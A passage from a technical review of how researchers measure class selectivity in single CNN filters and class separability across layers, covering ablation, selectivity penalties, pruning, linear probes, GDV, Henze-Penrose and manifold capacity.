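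With more than two classes, a researcher can ask how mixed the pictures are that activate a filter. Agrawal and colleagues collected a filter's activations at all positions in all pictures and gave each activation the label of its picture. For a threshold $\tau$, let $p_c(\tau)$ be the share of activations at or above $\tau$ that come from class $c$. The entropy measures how evenly the classes are mixed:

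$$H(\tau) = -\sum_c p_c(\tau)\,\log_2 p_c(\tau)$$

If half of these activations come from cats and half from dogs, the entropy is 1. If 90% come from cats, it is 0.47, and if all do, it is 0. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the entropy at every threshold and ranked filters by the area under the resulting curve, with the smallest area first. By this measure, filters became more selective from layer 1 to layer 7. A filter that responds to only a few of the cats also has low entropy, so a good rank does not mean that the filter detects the whole class.

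They tested this separately by looking for filters in the fifth layer that respond to all members of a class and to nothing else. They found filters close to this for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. To see how many filters a class needs, they trained a linear classifier for each class, ranked the 256 filters by the size of their weights in it, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. For cats, two filters gave half of the full performance, but reaching 90% took 20. Dogs needed 30, and cows and sofas needed 100. Most of the information about a class is therefore spread over many filters, and the few top-ranked filters hold only part of it.

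*Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks* (Malakhova, 2018) compared layers with a simpler score. For each filter, Malakhova took the largest activation on each picture, rescaled these values to between 0 and 1, and calculated the share of their sum that came from one category. The pictures showed faces, objects that look like faces, cars and dogs. In VGG16, early layers had many filters for cars and face-like objects, while the last convolutional layers had many for faces, even though ImageNet has no category for people. The numbers are hard to interpret because Malakhova set the cut-off for a selective filter at 0.01, and a filter that responds equally to four equally large categories already scores 0.25.

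### The class selectivity index

A filter can differ greatly between classes without having any effect on the network's answer, because later layers may ignore it. The direct way to find out is ablation, which means switching the filter off and measuring what the network loses. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used it to test whether the most class-selective units are also the most important. They took their measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

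$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. For a filter, they first averaged the feature map over its positions. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. It is meant for activations that are never negative.

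Unlike the mean difference, the index does not depend on scale. Averages of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5, and so do averages of 0.03 and 0.01, a gap that might have no practical effect on the next layer. The two scores can therefore rank the same filters in opposite order. The index also undervalues units that respond to several classes. A unit that is fully active for five of ten classes and silent for the other five separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues pointed out this weakness and got similar results when they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class.

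They tested three networks: a small one without convolutions for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer convolutional one for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, or one whole feature map in the convolutional networks, and measured how much worse the network did on test images. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the ranking of units by selectivity with their ranking by how much zeroing them hurt performance. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

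In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, and switching off many highly selective units did almost nothing. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to be less important. Combining layers could account for part of this negative correlation, because selectivity rises with depth and removing early filters does more damage. Morcos and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings within each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. Removing selective filters from the ImageNet network also did no more damage than removing others.

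The size of a filter's weights was unrelated to its selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation made filters less selective while increasing the information they carried about the classes, and that networks with it were more robust to losing filters. They concluded that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

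### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and measured accuracy separately for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally large classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

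More than half of the filters in that layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed, while no single filter changed overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Each class has only 200 test pictures, so the largest of 365 losses will always be above zero partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of filters in the same way. These caused smaller losses in the worst-affected class, so the damage from real filters is more than chance.

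Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective filters did less damage to overall accuracy. Among the scores they tested, only the weight norm was higher for filters whose removal did more damage. But for the class that suffered most, removing a more selective filter caused a larger loss of accuracy. A large weight norm predicted this loss too, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be why the weight norm works well for pruning.

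The selectivity scores also helped predict which class would be hurt most by removing a filter. Zhou and colleagues calculated a version of the index for every class, not only the preferred one, and trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from the values for filters in three networks. On filters from two other networks, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing at random among 365 classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, note that the class that is hurt isn't always the one the filter prefers, and that gains in other classes can offset the loss.

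The disagreement between the two studies is therefore mostly about what makes a filter important. If filters are ranked by how differently they respond to cats and dogs, the relevant test is accuracy on cats and dogs, because losing even a perfect cat detector would barely change accuracy over hundreds of classes.

Removing groups of filters had much larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed filters one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt the class most. Removing five filters lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random filters made almost no difference. How much a class depends on single filters also varies with training. When a network was trained with a random half of the last convolutional layer's filters switched off at each step, removing one filter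 from that layer did far less damage to any class, because the information was spread over more filters.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation can understate the importance of redundant filters, even when accuracy is measured class by class. If two filters both detect cats' ears, removing either one may do nothing because the other remains, so both will look unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who found selectivity unhelpful when they removed single units but beneficial when they removed many. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place, since the rest of the network has learned to work with them.

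Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the selectivity during training. A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its errors, and they added the average selectivity index to it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, a positive $\alpha$ rewards it, and at $\alpha = 0$ the network trains normally. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

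In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha = -1$ lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At $\alpha = -3$, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in normal training. Only stronger penalties reduced accuracy. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

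The penalty could have moved selectivity from single filters to combinations of filters without reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the weighted combination of filters with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty had therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network.

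A layer can separate the classes even if its units have low selectivity. Suppose one unit is active for cats and dogs, another for cats and horses, and neither for ships. Their activations are (1, 1) for cats, (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for horses and (0, 0) for ships, so the next layer can distinguish all four classes, even though each unit has a selectivity index of only 0.5. The experiments show that networks can work without filters that are each selective for one class, but not that they can work without differences between class means. In this example, the mean activations for cats and dogs differ as much as they would with a perfect dog-versus-cat filter.

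### Selective filters early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the course of training to explain why networks would learn so many selective filters if they don't need them. They followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training pictures. Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks of layers during the first epoch. In the first three blocks, it fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last block.

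They removed filters from one block at a time at different points in training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the last block, removing selective filters did more damage than random removal throughout training, as one would expect so close to the output. In the first three blocks, random removal always did more damage. Selective filters in these blocks mattered more in the first epochs than later, clearly in the first and third blocks and less so in the second. Even in the first epochs, they mattered less than average filters.

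Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three blocks, using the method of Leavitt and Morcos with a very strong penalty of $\alpha = -20$. Networks penalised from the start were clearly less accurate, while those whose penalty began after the first epoch or later did almost as well as normal networks. Networks penalised only in the first few epochs recovered, but needed more than 20 further epochs.

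They suggest that a network behaves almost like a linear one at the start of training, so its early and late layers respond to pictures in similar ways, and late layers can use selective filters in early layers as a shortcut. They did find that the layers were most alike at the start. If so, selective filters in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from this phase. A filter could rank near the top for how differently it responds to cats and dogs, yet contribute little to the trained network's decision.

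The evidence that early selectivity is necessary is less clear. A penalty of −1 made little difference even when applied from the start. Harm appeared at −5 and grew at −10 and −20, but penalties that strong might disrupt the first epoch for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help, and Ranadive and colleagues conclude that networks already learn about the right amount.

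### Choosing filters as a set

Scoring each filter separately also misses redundancy between filters. *Meta Filter Pruning to Accelerate Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three filters with weights (1, 1, 1), (1.1, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Ranking by norm would remove the third, but the network loses less if one of the first two is removed, because they are nearly identical and the next layer can rely more heavily on the one that remains. Ranking filters by how well they separate classes has the same limitation, since the ten filters that best separate cats from dogs may all detect the same feature, such as ears.

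Some pruning methods use the classes directly. Zhuang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination-aware Channel Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, added classification losses at intermediate layers and kept the filters that contributed most to telling classes apart. The 2022 pruning study that compared weight norms between layers took the 5% of pictures that each filter responded to most strongly and calculated the entropy of their labels, which measures how mixed the classes are. Removing the half of the filters with the highest entropy from part of VGG16 did little harm, but removing the half with the lowest entropy did severe harm.

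This seems to contradict the finding that selective filters in most of ResNet-50 are less important than random ones, but the two studies used different networks and scores. The 5% of pictures that activate a filter most strongly can also come from a few classes even if its average response is similar for all classes. Ranking filters by entropy was only slightly better for pruning than ranking them by weight norm. With the same method of choosing layers, accuracy was 93.38% with entropy and 93.12% with the norm on CIFAR-10, and 73.82% and 73.49% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version.

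Levin and Singer (2025), in *CoSeP*, try to avoid duplicates by recording which classes each filter separates. They average the feature map over its positions and calculate the filter's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every class. For classes $a$ and $b$, they treat the activations as bell curves and measure how little the curves overlap:

$$B_{ab} = \frac{(\mu_a-\mu_b)^2}{4(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}{2\sigma_a\sigma_b} \qquad\qquad J_{ab} = 2\left(1-e^{-B_{ab}}\right)$$

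The score $J$ runs from 0 for identical curves to 2 for curves that don't overlap. Unlike the mean difference, it accounts for the spread within each class. A filter with means of 2 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both classes scores 0.79, while one with means of 13 and 5 and a standard deviation of 10 in both scores 0.15. $J$ can also detect classes that differ only in their spread. If both means are 1 but the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, the mean difference is zero and $J$ is 1.11. Because the maps are averaged first, $J$ doesn't detect filters like Q, whose response differs between classes only in position.

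A filter's scores for all pairs of classes form its class-separability profile. Ten classes make 45 pairs. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would make 499,500, so Levin and Singer use only the 100 ImageNet classes that the layer separates best from the rest, which leaves 4,950. They group filters with similar profiles into clusters, keep the filter with the largest weights from each cluster, and remove the others. They use the data to choose the number of clusters, stopping where adding more barely improves the grouping. After removing filters from a layer, they train the network briefly so that it can adapt.

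On ImageNet, this reduced the computation of a ResNet-50 by a factor of 2.3 and raised its accuracy from 76.32% to 76.98%. A network that kept the same number of filters per layer, chosen at random, reached 74.58%. Because the networks are trained again after pruning, these results show which filters a network can learn to do without, not which ones it was using before. When Levin and Singer pruned all layers of a VGG16 first and did the same amount of training only at the end, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.37% instead of 93.92%, not far above the 91.88% for random filters.

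Levin and Singer attribute the advantage over random filters to keeping filters that separate different classes. However, they report the same accuracies for random pruning in a second comparison, and there they describe it as picking one random filter from each cluster. If that description is correct, the random networks also had filters from every cluster, and the advantage comes from the choice within clusters. On ResNet-50, keeping the filter with the largest weights in each cluster gave 76.98% accuracy, compared with 76.40% for keeping the most central one, so part of the gain comes from preferring filters with large weights. Li and colleagues also preferred such filters in 2016, but they added up the absolute values of the weights, while Levin and Singer take the square root of the summed squares.

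## Measuring the separation of whole layers, 2016 to 2020

Information about a class is usually spread over many filters, so researchers from 2016 on developed scores that use all of a layer's activations together.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a small classifier to each layer of a network. For an activation vector $h$, this linear probe calculates a probability for every class:

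$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ contains one row of weights per class and $b$ one constant per class. The softmax function turns the resulting class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the network unchanged. The layer's score is the probe's error on pictures not used to train it.

Probes often do better at deeper layers, even though each layer can only keep or lose information that the pixels already contain. A probe measures how much of this information a weighted sum can use. For example, the filter from the first section outputs 0 or 2 for cats and 1 for dogs. This output is enough to tell the two animals apart, but no single cut-off separates them. If the next layer calculates the distance from 1, it outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and a single cut-off works.

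Alain and Bengio tested ResNet-50 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each of the network's 16 blocks adds a correction to its input. They reduced each feature map to one number, so the probes received more numbers at deeper layers, where the network has more filters.

| Blocks | Numbers per picture | Probe error at first block | Probe error at last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
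| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error rose only once, by one percentage point between blocks 7 and 8. The extra numbers may explain part of the improvement with depth, but not all of it, because the error fell by 26 points between blocks 8 and 13, where the count of numbers stayed the same. The probe had an error of 99% at the input, but the same reduction leaves only three numbers there, one for each colour.

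Alain and Bengio also probed 17 layers of Inception v3, another ImageNet network. Some of its layers have hundreds of thousands of activations, so they gave each probe 1,000 chosen at random, which was a quarter of the activations in the smallest layers and about 0.2% in the largest. They acknowledged that this favoured some layers, but most of the 17 were similar in size. The error again fell from layer to layer almost without exception. They found this surprising, because training rewards linear separation only at the last layer.

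Probes can also reveal layers that contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network to classify handwritten digits, with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

A probe's error depends on the amount of training data as well as on the layer, as in Krug and Stober's study of 126 demographic groups. A low error also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found.

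### Keeping every picture of a class

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures how close two classes are to linear separation by comparing every picture of one class with every picture of the other, instead of using accuracy. It looks for the direction that puts the largest share of cat–dog pairs in the right order, with the cat further along than the dog. The share is 1 if the classes are linearly separable, but otherwise it can differ from accuracy. If three dogs are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and three cats are at 2, 4 and 5, eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, but the best cut-off classifies only five of the six pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues preferred such counts to scores based on class means, which a few extreme activations can shift.

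Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, made the measure one-sided. They consider only boundaries that keep every picture of a target class $A$ on one side, and count how many pictures of the competing class $B$ end up on that side too:

$$s(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\,\min_{H \supseteq A}\,|B \cap H|$$

Here $H$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and $|A|$ is the number of pictures in $A$. Suppose there are 100 cats and 100 dogs. If the best boundary that keeps all the cats on one side leaves 20 dogs with them, the score for cats is 0.8. If the best boundary that keeps all the dogs on one side leaves only 5 cats with them, the score for dogs is 0.95. A probe's accuracy does not show this asymmetry. The score never exceeds the best accuracy of any linear classifier, and equals it only if the classes are separable. It is very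 sensitive to outliers in the target class, because keeping a single cat that lies among the dogs can put many dogs on the cats' side.

Wei and colleagues proved that the score stays the same when a layer multiplies the activations by weights and adds constants, as long as different inputs still give different outputs. Only the nonlinear step that follows can improve linear separation. They observed this in a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. After 20 epochs of training, they could prove that 6 classes were each linearly separable from all the others in the training set before the nonlinear step of the first block, and 177 after it. From the third block on, the count was 177 both before and after the step. Some of the remaining 23 classes may be separable too, because the search for a boundary does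 not always find the best one.

By this strict test, most classes in the transformer were separable on training pictures from the first block on, so the number of separable classes changes little across layers. Alain and Bengio measured errors on new pictures, which leaves more room for improvement with depth.

### The General Discrimination Value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, wanted a score without a trained classifier. They argued that adding one distorts the network. This does not apply to probes on a frozen network, but it is true that a probe's accuracy describes the layer and the probe together. Their General Discrimination Value (GDV) uses only distances between activation vectors. It first rescales each unit's activation $h$ by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all pictures:

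$$s = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\left(\bar d_{\text{within}} - \bar d_{\text{between}}\right)$$

$\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance, after rescaling, between two pictures of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{between}}$ is the average between pictures of different classes. Dividing by the square root of the number of units, $p$, corrects for the width of the layer. The GDV is 0 if the labels are random and becomes more negative as the classes separate. Schilling and colleagues checked it on two artificial clouds of points centred on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The GDV was −0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, and −0.14 with a standard deviation of 1.

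The GDV can reach −1, which they describe as perfect separation, only when there are two classes. With ten equally large classes, it cannot fall below about −0.75, even if every class shrinks to a point, because for the same overall spread, ten points are closer together on average than two. GDVs for different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable.

Rescaling prevents units with large activations from dominating the score, but it gives irrelevant units as much weight as useful ones. Suppose one unit has one value for every picture of a cat and another for every picture of a dog. That unit alone has a GDV of −1. If the layer also has three units that vary randomly, the GDV is only about −0.2, though a linear classifier could still separate the cats from the dogs perfectly.

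Schilling and colleagues trained networks with 15 layers and no convolutions on MNIST, fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the GDV fell rapidly over the first five layers to about −0.4 and then levelled off. On fashion-MNIST, the rapid fall began after two layers and ended at about −0.3. On CIFAR-10, the GDV stayed level or rose for five layers, then fell to about −0.1 and continued to fall slowly. They call the phase before the fall an energy barrier and suggest that a network must prepare complex pictures before it can separate their classes.

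The early rise on CIFAR-10 does not necessarily mean that the classes became harder for a linear classifier to separate. Schilling and colleagues applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial data sets, which changed the GDV by up to about 0.1 in either direction. A linear classifier can undo any such transformation that loses no information. The whole improvement on CIFAR-10, from −0.03 at the input to −0.1, is within that range, though the artificial data had at most ten dimensions and the network layers had over 100.

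They also trained networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10. The GDV at any layer was about the same in all of them, so it depended on the layer's distance from the input rather than from the output. They suggest that each data set has one best sequence of transformations, and that a shallow network completes only the beginning of it.

ResNet-50's profile differed greatly from the one Alain and Bengio found with probes. Schilling and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet but tested it on pictures from Caltech-101, another collection of object photographs. Across some 170 layers, the GDV never fell rapidly until the second-to-last layer, where it dropped sharply. That layer combines the features from all positions in the picture. They attribute the flat part to the complexity of the pictures and the mismatch with the training data. The measure probably contributed too, because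 Alain and Bengio had summarised each feature map before comparing pictures, which makes an object's position matter much less.

### Separation without labels

Schilling and colleagues also tested a Deep Belief Network, a stack of layers that learn one after another to reconstruct the activations of the layer below. They trained it on MNIST images without digit labels. The GDV still fell steadily for about 30 layers and then slowly rose again. It started lower and fell faster for the digits 0, 1 and 6, which look different from each other, than for 4, 7 and 9.

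To see what the layers had learned, they ran the network backwards from the most active units of a layer to produce a typical picture of each digit. The pictures were blurry in the early layers, became clearest around layer 30, and then grew blurry again.

Schilling and colleagues suggest that each layer compresses its input, which brings similar pictures together, and that after 30 layers the network begins to merge different digits as well. When they used only some of the digits, the final rise disappeared, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Separation in a layer profile therefore need not result from training on the classes. However, handwritten digits already form fairly distinct groups as pixels, and the experiment does not show whether photographs would behave the same way.

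### The Henze-Penrose statistic before and after training

Average distances describe compact, round clouds well but can miss other shapes. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, used the Henze-Penrose statistic, which makes no assumption about shape. It starts from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the activation vectors of two classes. Let $S$ be the number of lines that join pictures of different classes, and let the classes have $n$ and $m$ pictures:

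$$\mathcal{H} = 1 - S\,\frac{n+m}{2nm}$$

For 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, the tree has 1,999 lines. If the animals are thoroughly mixed, about 1,000 lines join a cat to a dog and $\mathcal{H}$ is about 0. If they form two distant clusters, only one line joins a cat to a dog and $\mathcal{H}$ is 0.999. A ring of cats around a cluster of dogs would also score close to 1, although the class means coincide and no linear classifier can separate the classes. Once only one line joins the two classes, moving them further apart does not raise the score.

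Waagen and colleagues used a small network with four convolutional layers followed by two dense layers, in which every unit receives all the activations of the previous layer. They trained five copies on MNIST, five on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, each "class" is a random mixture of all ten, so the network can only memorise the training pictures. They calculated $\mathcal{H}$ for all 45 pairs of classes at 14 points in each network, using 1,000 pictures per class. They called a difference between two averages significant if fewer than 2.5% of 50,000 random shuffles of the values produced a difference as large.

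Even in the raw pixels, every pair of digits scored between 0.9 and 1, with the pair 4 and 9 lowest. Pairs of CIFAR-10 classes scored between 0.05 and 0.8. Cats and dogs were among the hardest to separate, and ships and frogs the easiest. With shuffled labels, the scores were close to 0.

Before training, the random weights left the average score almost unchanged up to the last dense layer. Waagen and colleagues explain this with a theorem that random projections into enough dimensions roughly preserve distances. The average fell at the last layer, which reduces 512 numbers to 10, by about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 with true labels and by 0.14 to 0.22 on MNIST.

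Training changed the average score at each layer as follows. The ranges cover the five networks in each condition. The convolutional layers are measured before the rectifier, which sets negative activations to zero.

| Layer | CIFAR-10, true labels | CIFAR-10, shuffled labels | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | −0.008 to 0.005 | −0.007 to 0.000 | 0.001 to 0.004 |
| Convolution 2 | −0.017 to 0.039 | −0.014 to 0.007 | 0.001 to 0.004 |
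| Convolution 3 | 0.097 to 0.168 | −0.021 to 0.009 | 0.000 to 0.001 |
| Convolution 4 | 0.129 to 0.205 | −0.014 to 0.008 | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Dense, 512 units | 0.225 to 0.258 | 0.024 to 0.049 | 0.007 to 0.009 |
| Dense, 10 units | 0.610 to 0.718 | 0.989 to 1.002 | 0.152 to 0.234 |

With true CIFAR-10 labels, the third and fourth convolutional layers improved significantly in all five networks, but the first two improved significantly in none. No convolutional layer improved significantly on MNIST, and with shuffled labels only one did, in one network. Both dense layers improved significantly in every network. On MNIST, most of the large change at the last layer only made up for the loss that random weights had caused there. In the trained MNIST networks, the last layer scored only 0.004 to 0.005 higher than the layer before it.

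As Waagen and colleagues caution, the lack of significant changes in early layers is weak evidence that nothing changed. Pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 differ so much in how hard they are to separate that a small average improvement is hard to detect from 45 values.

They also compared each layer of the trained networks with the one before. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, the last dense layer added the most separation, between 0.15 and 0.29. The step that keeps the largest value in each small region after the fourth convolution added 0.06 to 0.17. The rectifier after the fourth convolution lowered the average separation in all five networks, by 0.13 in one.

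With shuffled labels, the first dense layer and its rectifier added about 0.24 to the score, and the last dense layer added about 0.75. The dense layers alone therefore took the training pictures from completely mixed to completely separate, and Waagen and colleagues conclude that these layers memorised the labels. On new pictures, no layer consistently improved separation. Even with true labels, the last dense layer improved the score on new pictures by only about 40% as much as on training pictures. A profile calculated on training pictures can greatly overstate how well layers near the output separate new ones.

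### Manifold capacity

The scores so far compare particular classes. Manifold capacity instead measures how many classes a layer can separate for each dimension it has. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, call the cloud of activation vectors of one class its manifold. Suppose a researcher assigns each of $P$ classes at random to one of two groups. A linear classifier then has to put every picture of every class on the side of its group. This is easy if the activation vectors have many dimensions and impossible if they have too few. If $N_c$ is the number of dimensions at which half of all random groupings are separable, the capacity is:

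$$\alpha_c = \frac{P}{N_c}$$

*Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) describes how to measure this directly. The method tests 101 random groupings at a given number of dimensions and counts how many are separable. If more than half are, it tries fewer dimensions, and otherwise more, until about half are separable. If 50 classes need 500 dimensions, the capacity is 0.1. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes capacity as how tightly the clouds can be packed and still be separated.

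The capacity is at most 2, when each class has shrunk to a point. Its lower limit is $2/M$, when each class consists of $M$ unrelated points. For 1,000 pictures per class, this limit is 0.002.

Cohen and colleagues estimate the capacity from the shape of the clouds. When a classifier separates the groups, only one point per class determines the position of the boundary. This anchor point is either one of the class's vectors or lies between them, and it changes with the grouping. Its variation over many groupings gives the cloud's effective radius, measured relative to the distance between class means, and its effective dimension, the number of directions in which the anchor point varies. Reducing either one raises the capacity. For clouds that extend without limit in $D$ directions, the capacity is $1/(D + \tfrac12)$, or about 0.012 for 80 directions and 0.049 for 20.

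They applied this to AlexNet, using sets of 50 ImageNet classes and the highest-scoring 10% of pictures in each class. The effective dimension fell from more than 80 in early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from over 1.4 to 0.8. When they used all of the roughly 1,000 pictures in each class, the capacity in the pixels was at the level of random points, and the capacity in the last layers was about ten times higher. By the formula, 50 classes would need roughly 2,500 dimensions in the last layers, compared with 25,000 in the pixels.

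Most of the increase in capacity came in the last layers of both AlexNet and VGG16. VGG16, the deeper network, reached a higher capacity. The effective dimension rose in the middle layers before falling. Shuffling the labels removed the increase in capacity, and an untrained AlexNet showed very little of it.

Capacity is a strict measure, since one picture on the wrong side makes a grouping inseparable. It is also an average over random groupings, so a layer can have a high capacity and still confuse cats with dogs. The estimate is also less reliable when the clouds are related, for example because similar animals have similar class means. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2023) showed in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* that related class means lower the capacity, while clouds that vary in the same directions are easier to separate. They also found that an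 earlier approximate correction for related means considerably overestimated the capacity in the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained without labels. They did not test AlexNet or VGG16, but Cohen and colleagues found most of the increase in capacity in the later layers of those networks.

### Moving the means and shrinking the spread

These scores show where classes separate but not how a layer separates them. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, proposed two mechanisms, one that moves the class means apart and one that shrinks the spread around them. They measured the result with a version of the Fisher ratio that takes the direction of the spread into account:

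$$F = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \mu_c^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,\mu_c$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\mu_c$ is a class mean measured from the overall mean, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within classes. $F$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within classes. Adding an independent filter with the same mean for cats and dogs leaves $F$ unchanged but lowers the simpler ratio $R$ from the first section.

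A rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, can separate class means that coincide. Suppose a filter's output follows a bell curve centered on zero for both cats and dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. The class means are equal, so the Fisher ratio is 0. The rectifier turns the difference in spread into a difference in means, which become about 0.4 for cats and 1.2 for dogs. The network loses no information if it also has a copy of the filter with the opposite sign, because the two rectified outputs together determine the original. Zarka and colleagues proved that rectifying the outputs of such a pair never lowers the Fisher ratio or makes the best linear classifier worse.

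Soft thresholding reduces the spread. It moves every activation towards zero by a fixed amount $\lambda$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda$ to zero:

$$\rho(u) = \mathrm{sign}(u)\,\max(|u| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, activations of 0.4 and −0.7 both become 0, and 5 becomes 4. If a few large activations identify the class and many small ones vary from picture to picture, thresholding removes most of the variation but moves the class mean only slightly. Zarka and colleagues proved that the spread shrinks under assumptions of this kind, but could not derive how much the Fisher ratio rises.

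They compared soft thresholding with taking absolute values, which has a similar effect to a rectifier here, in networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, both lowered the error of a linear classifier from 7.4% to about 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, soft thresholding lowered it from 60.5% to 34.8%, and taking absolute values lowered it to 28.1%. MNIST digits are centred, so the average images of the classes already differ. Objects in CIFAR-10 appear in different positions, which makes the average image of each class an almost uniform patch of colour, so the network first has to separate the class means.

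For a deeper network, they alternated layers that use rectifiers with layers that shrink the spread. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 7.6%, compared with 8.8% for a ResNet with 20 layers. The Fisher ratio from the input to the eighth layer was:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher ratio | 1.8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 25 | 40 |

The ratio rose at every even layer, where the network shrinks the spread. The odd layers improved it a lot at first but little afterwards, and layer 3 lowered it, probably because these layers also discard some dimensions. The roles of the odd and even layers overlap, because the version with the lowest error also used a rectifier with a threshold in the even layers, which can move the means too. The results show that the two mechanisms are enough for good classification, but not that an ordinary ResNet works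 this way.

### Steady separation as the accepted view

By 2020, researchers widely believed that a classifier separates its classes a little more at each layer. Zarka and colleagues opened their paper by presenting this as an established experimental result. The clearest evidence for a steady rise came from Alain and Bengio's probes, whose errors fell at almost every layer of two large networks. Papyan and colleagues had just reported neural collapse, the end point of this process, in which the last-layer activations of each class shrink to their mean. The capacity experiments also showed an overall rise, but most of it came in the later layers. When measured by the GDV on CIFAR-10 or by Henze-Penrose scores, separation stayed flat or declined at some layers.

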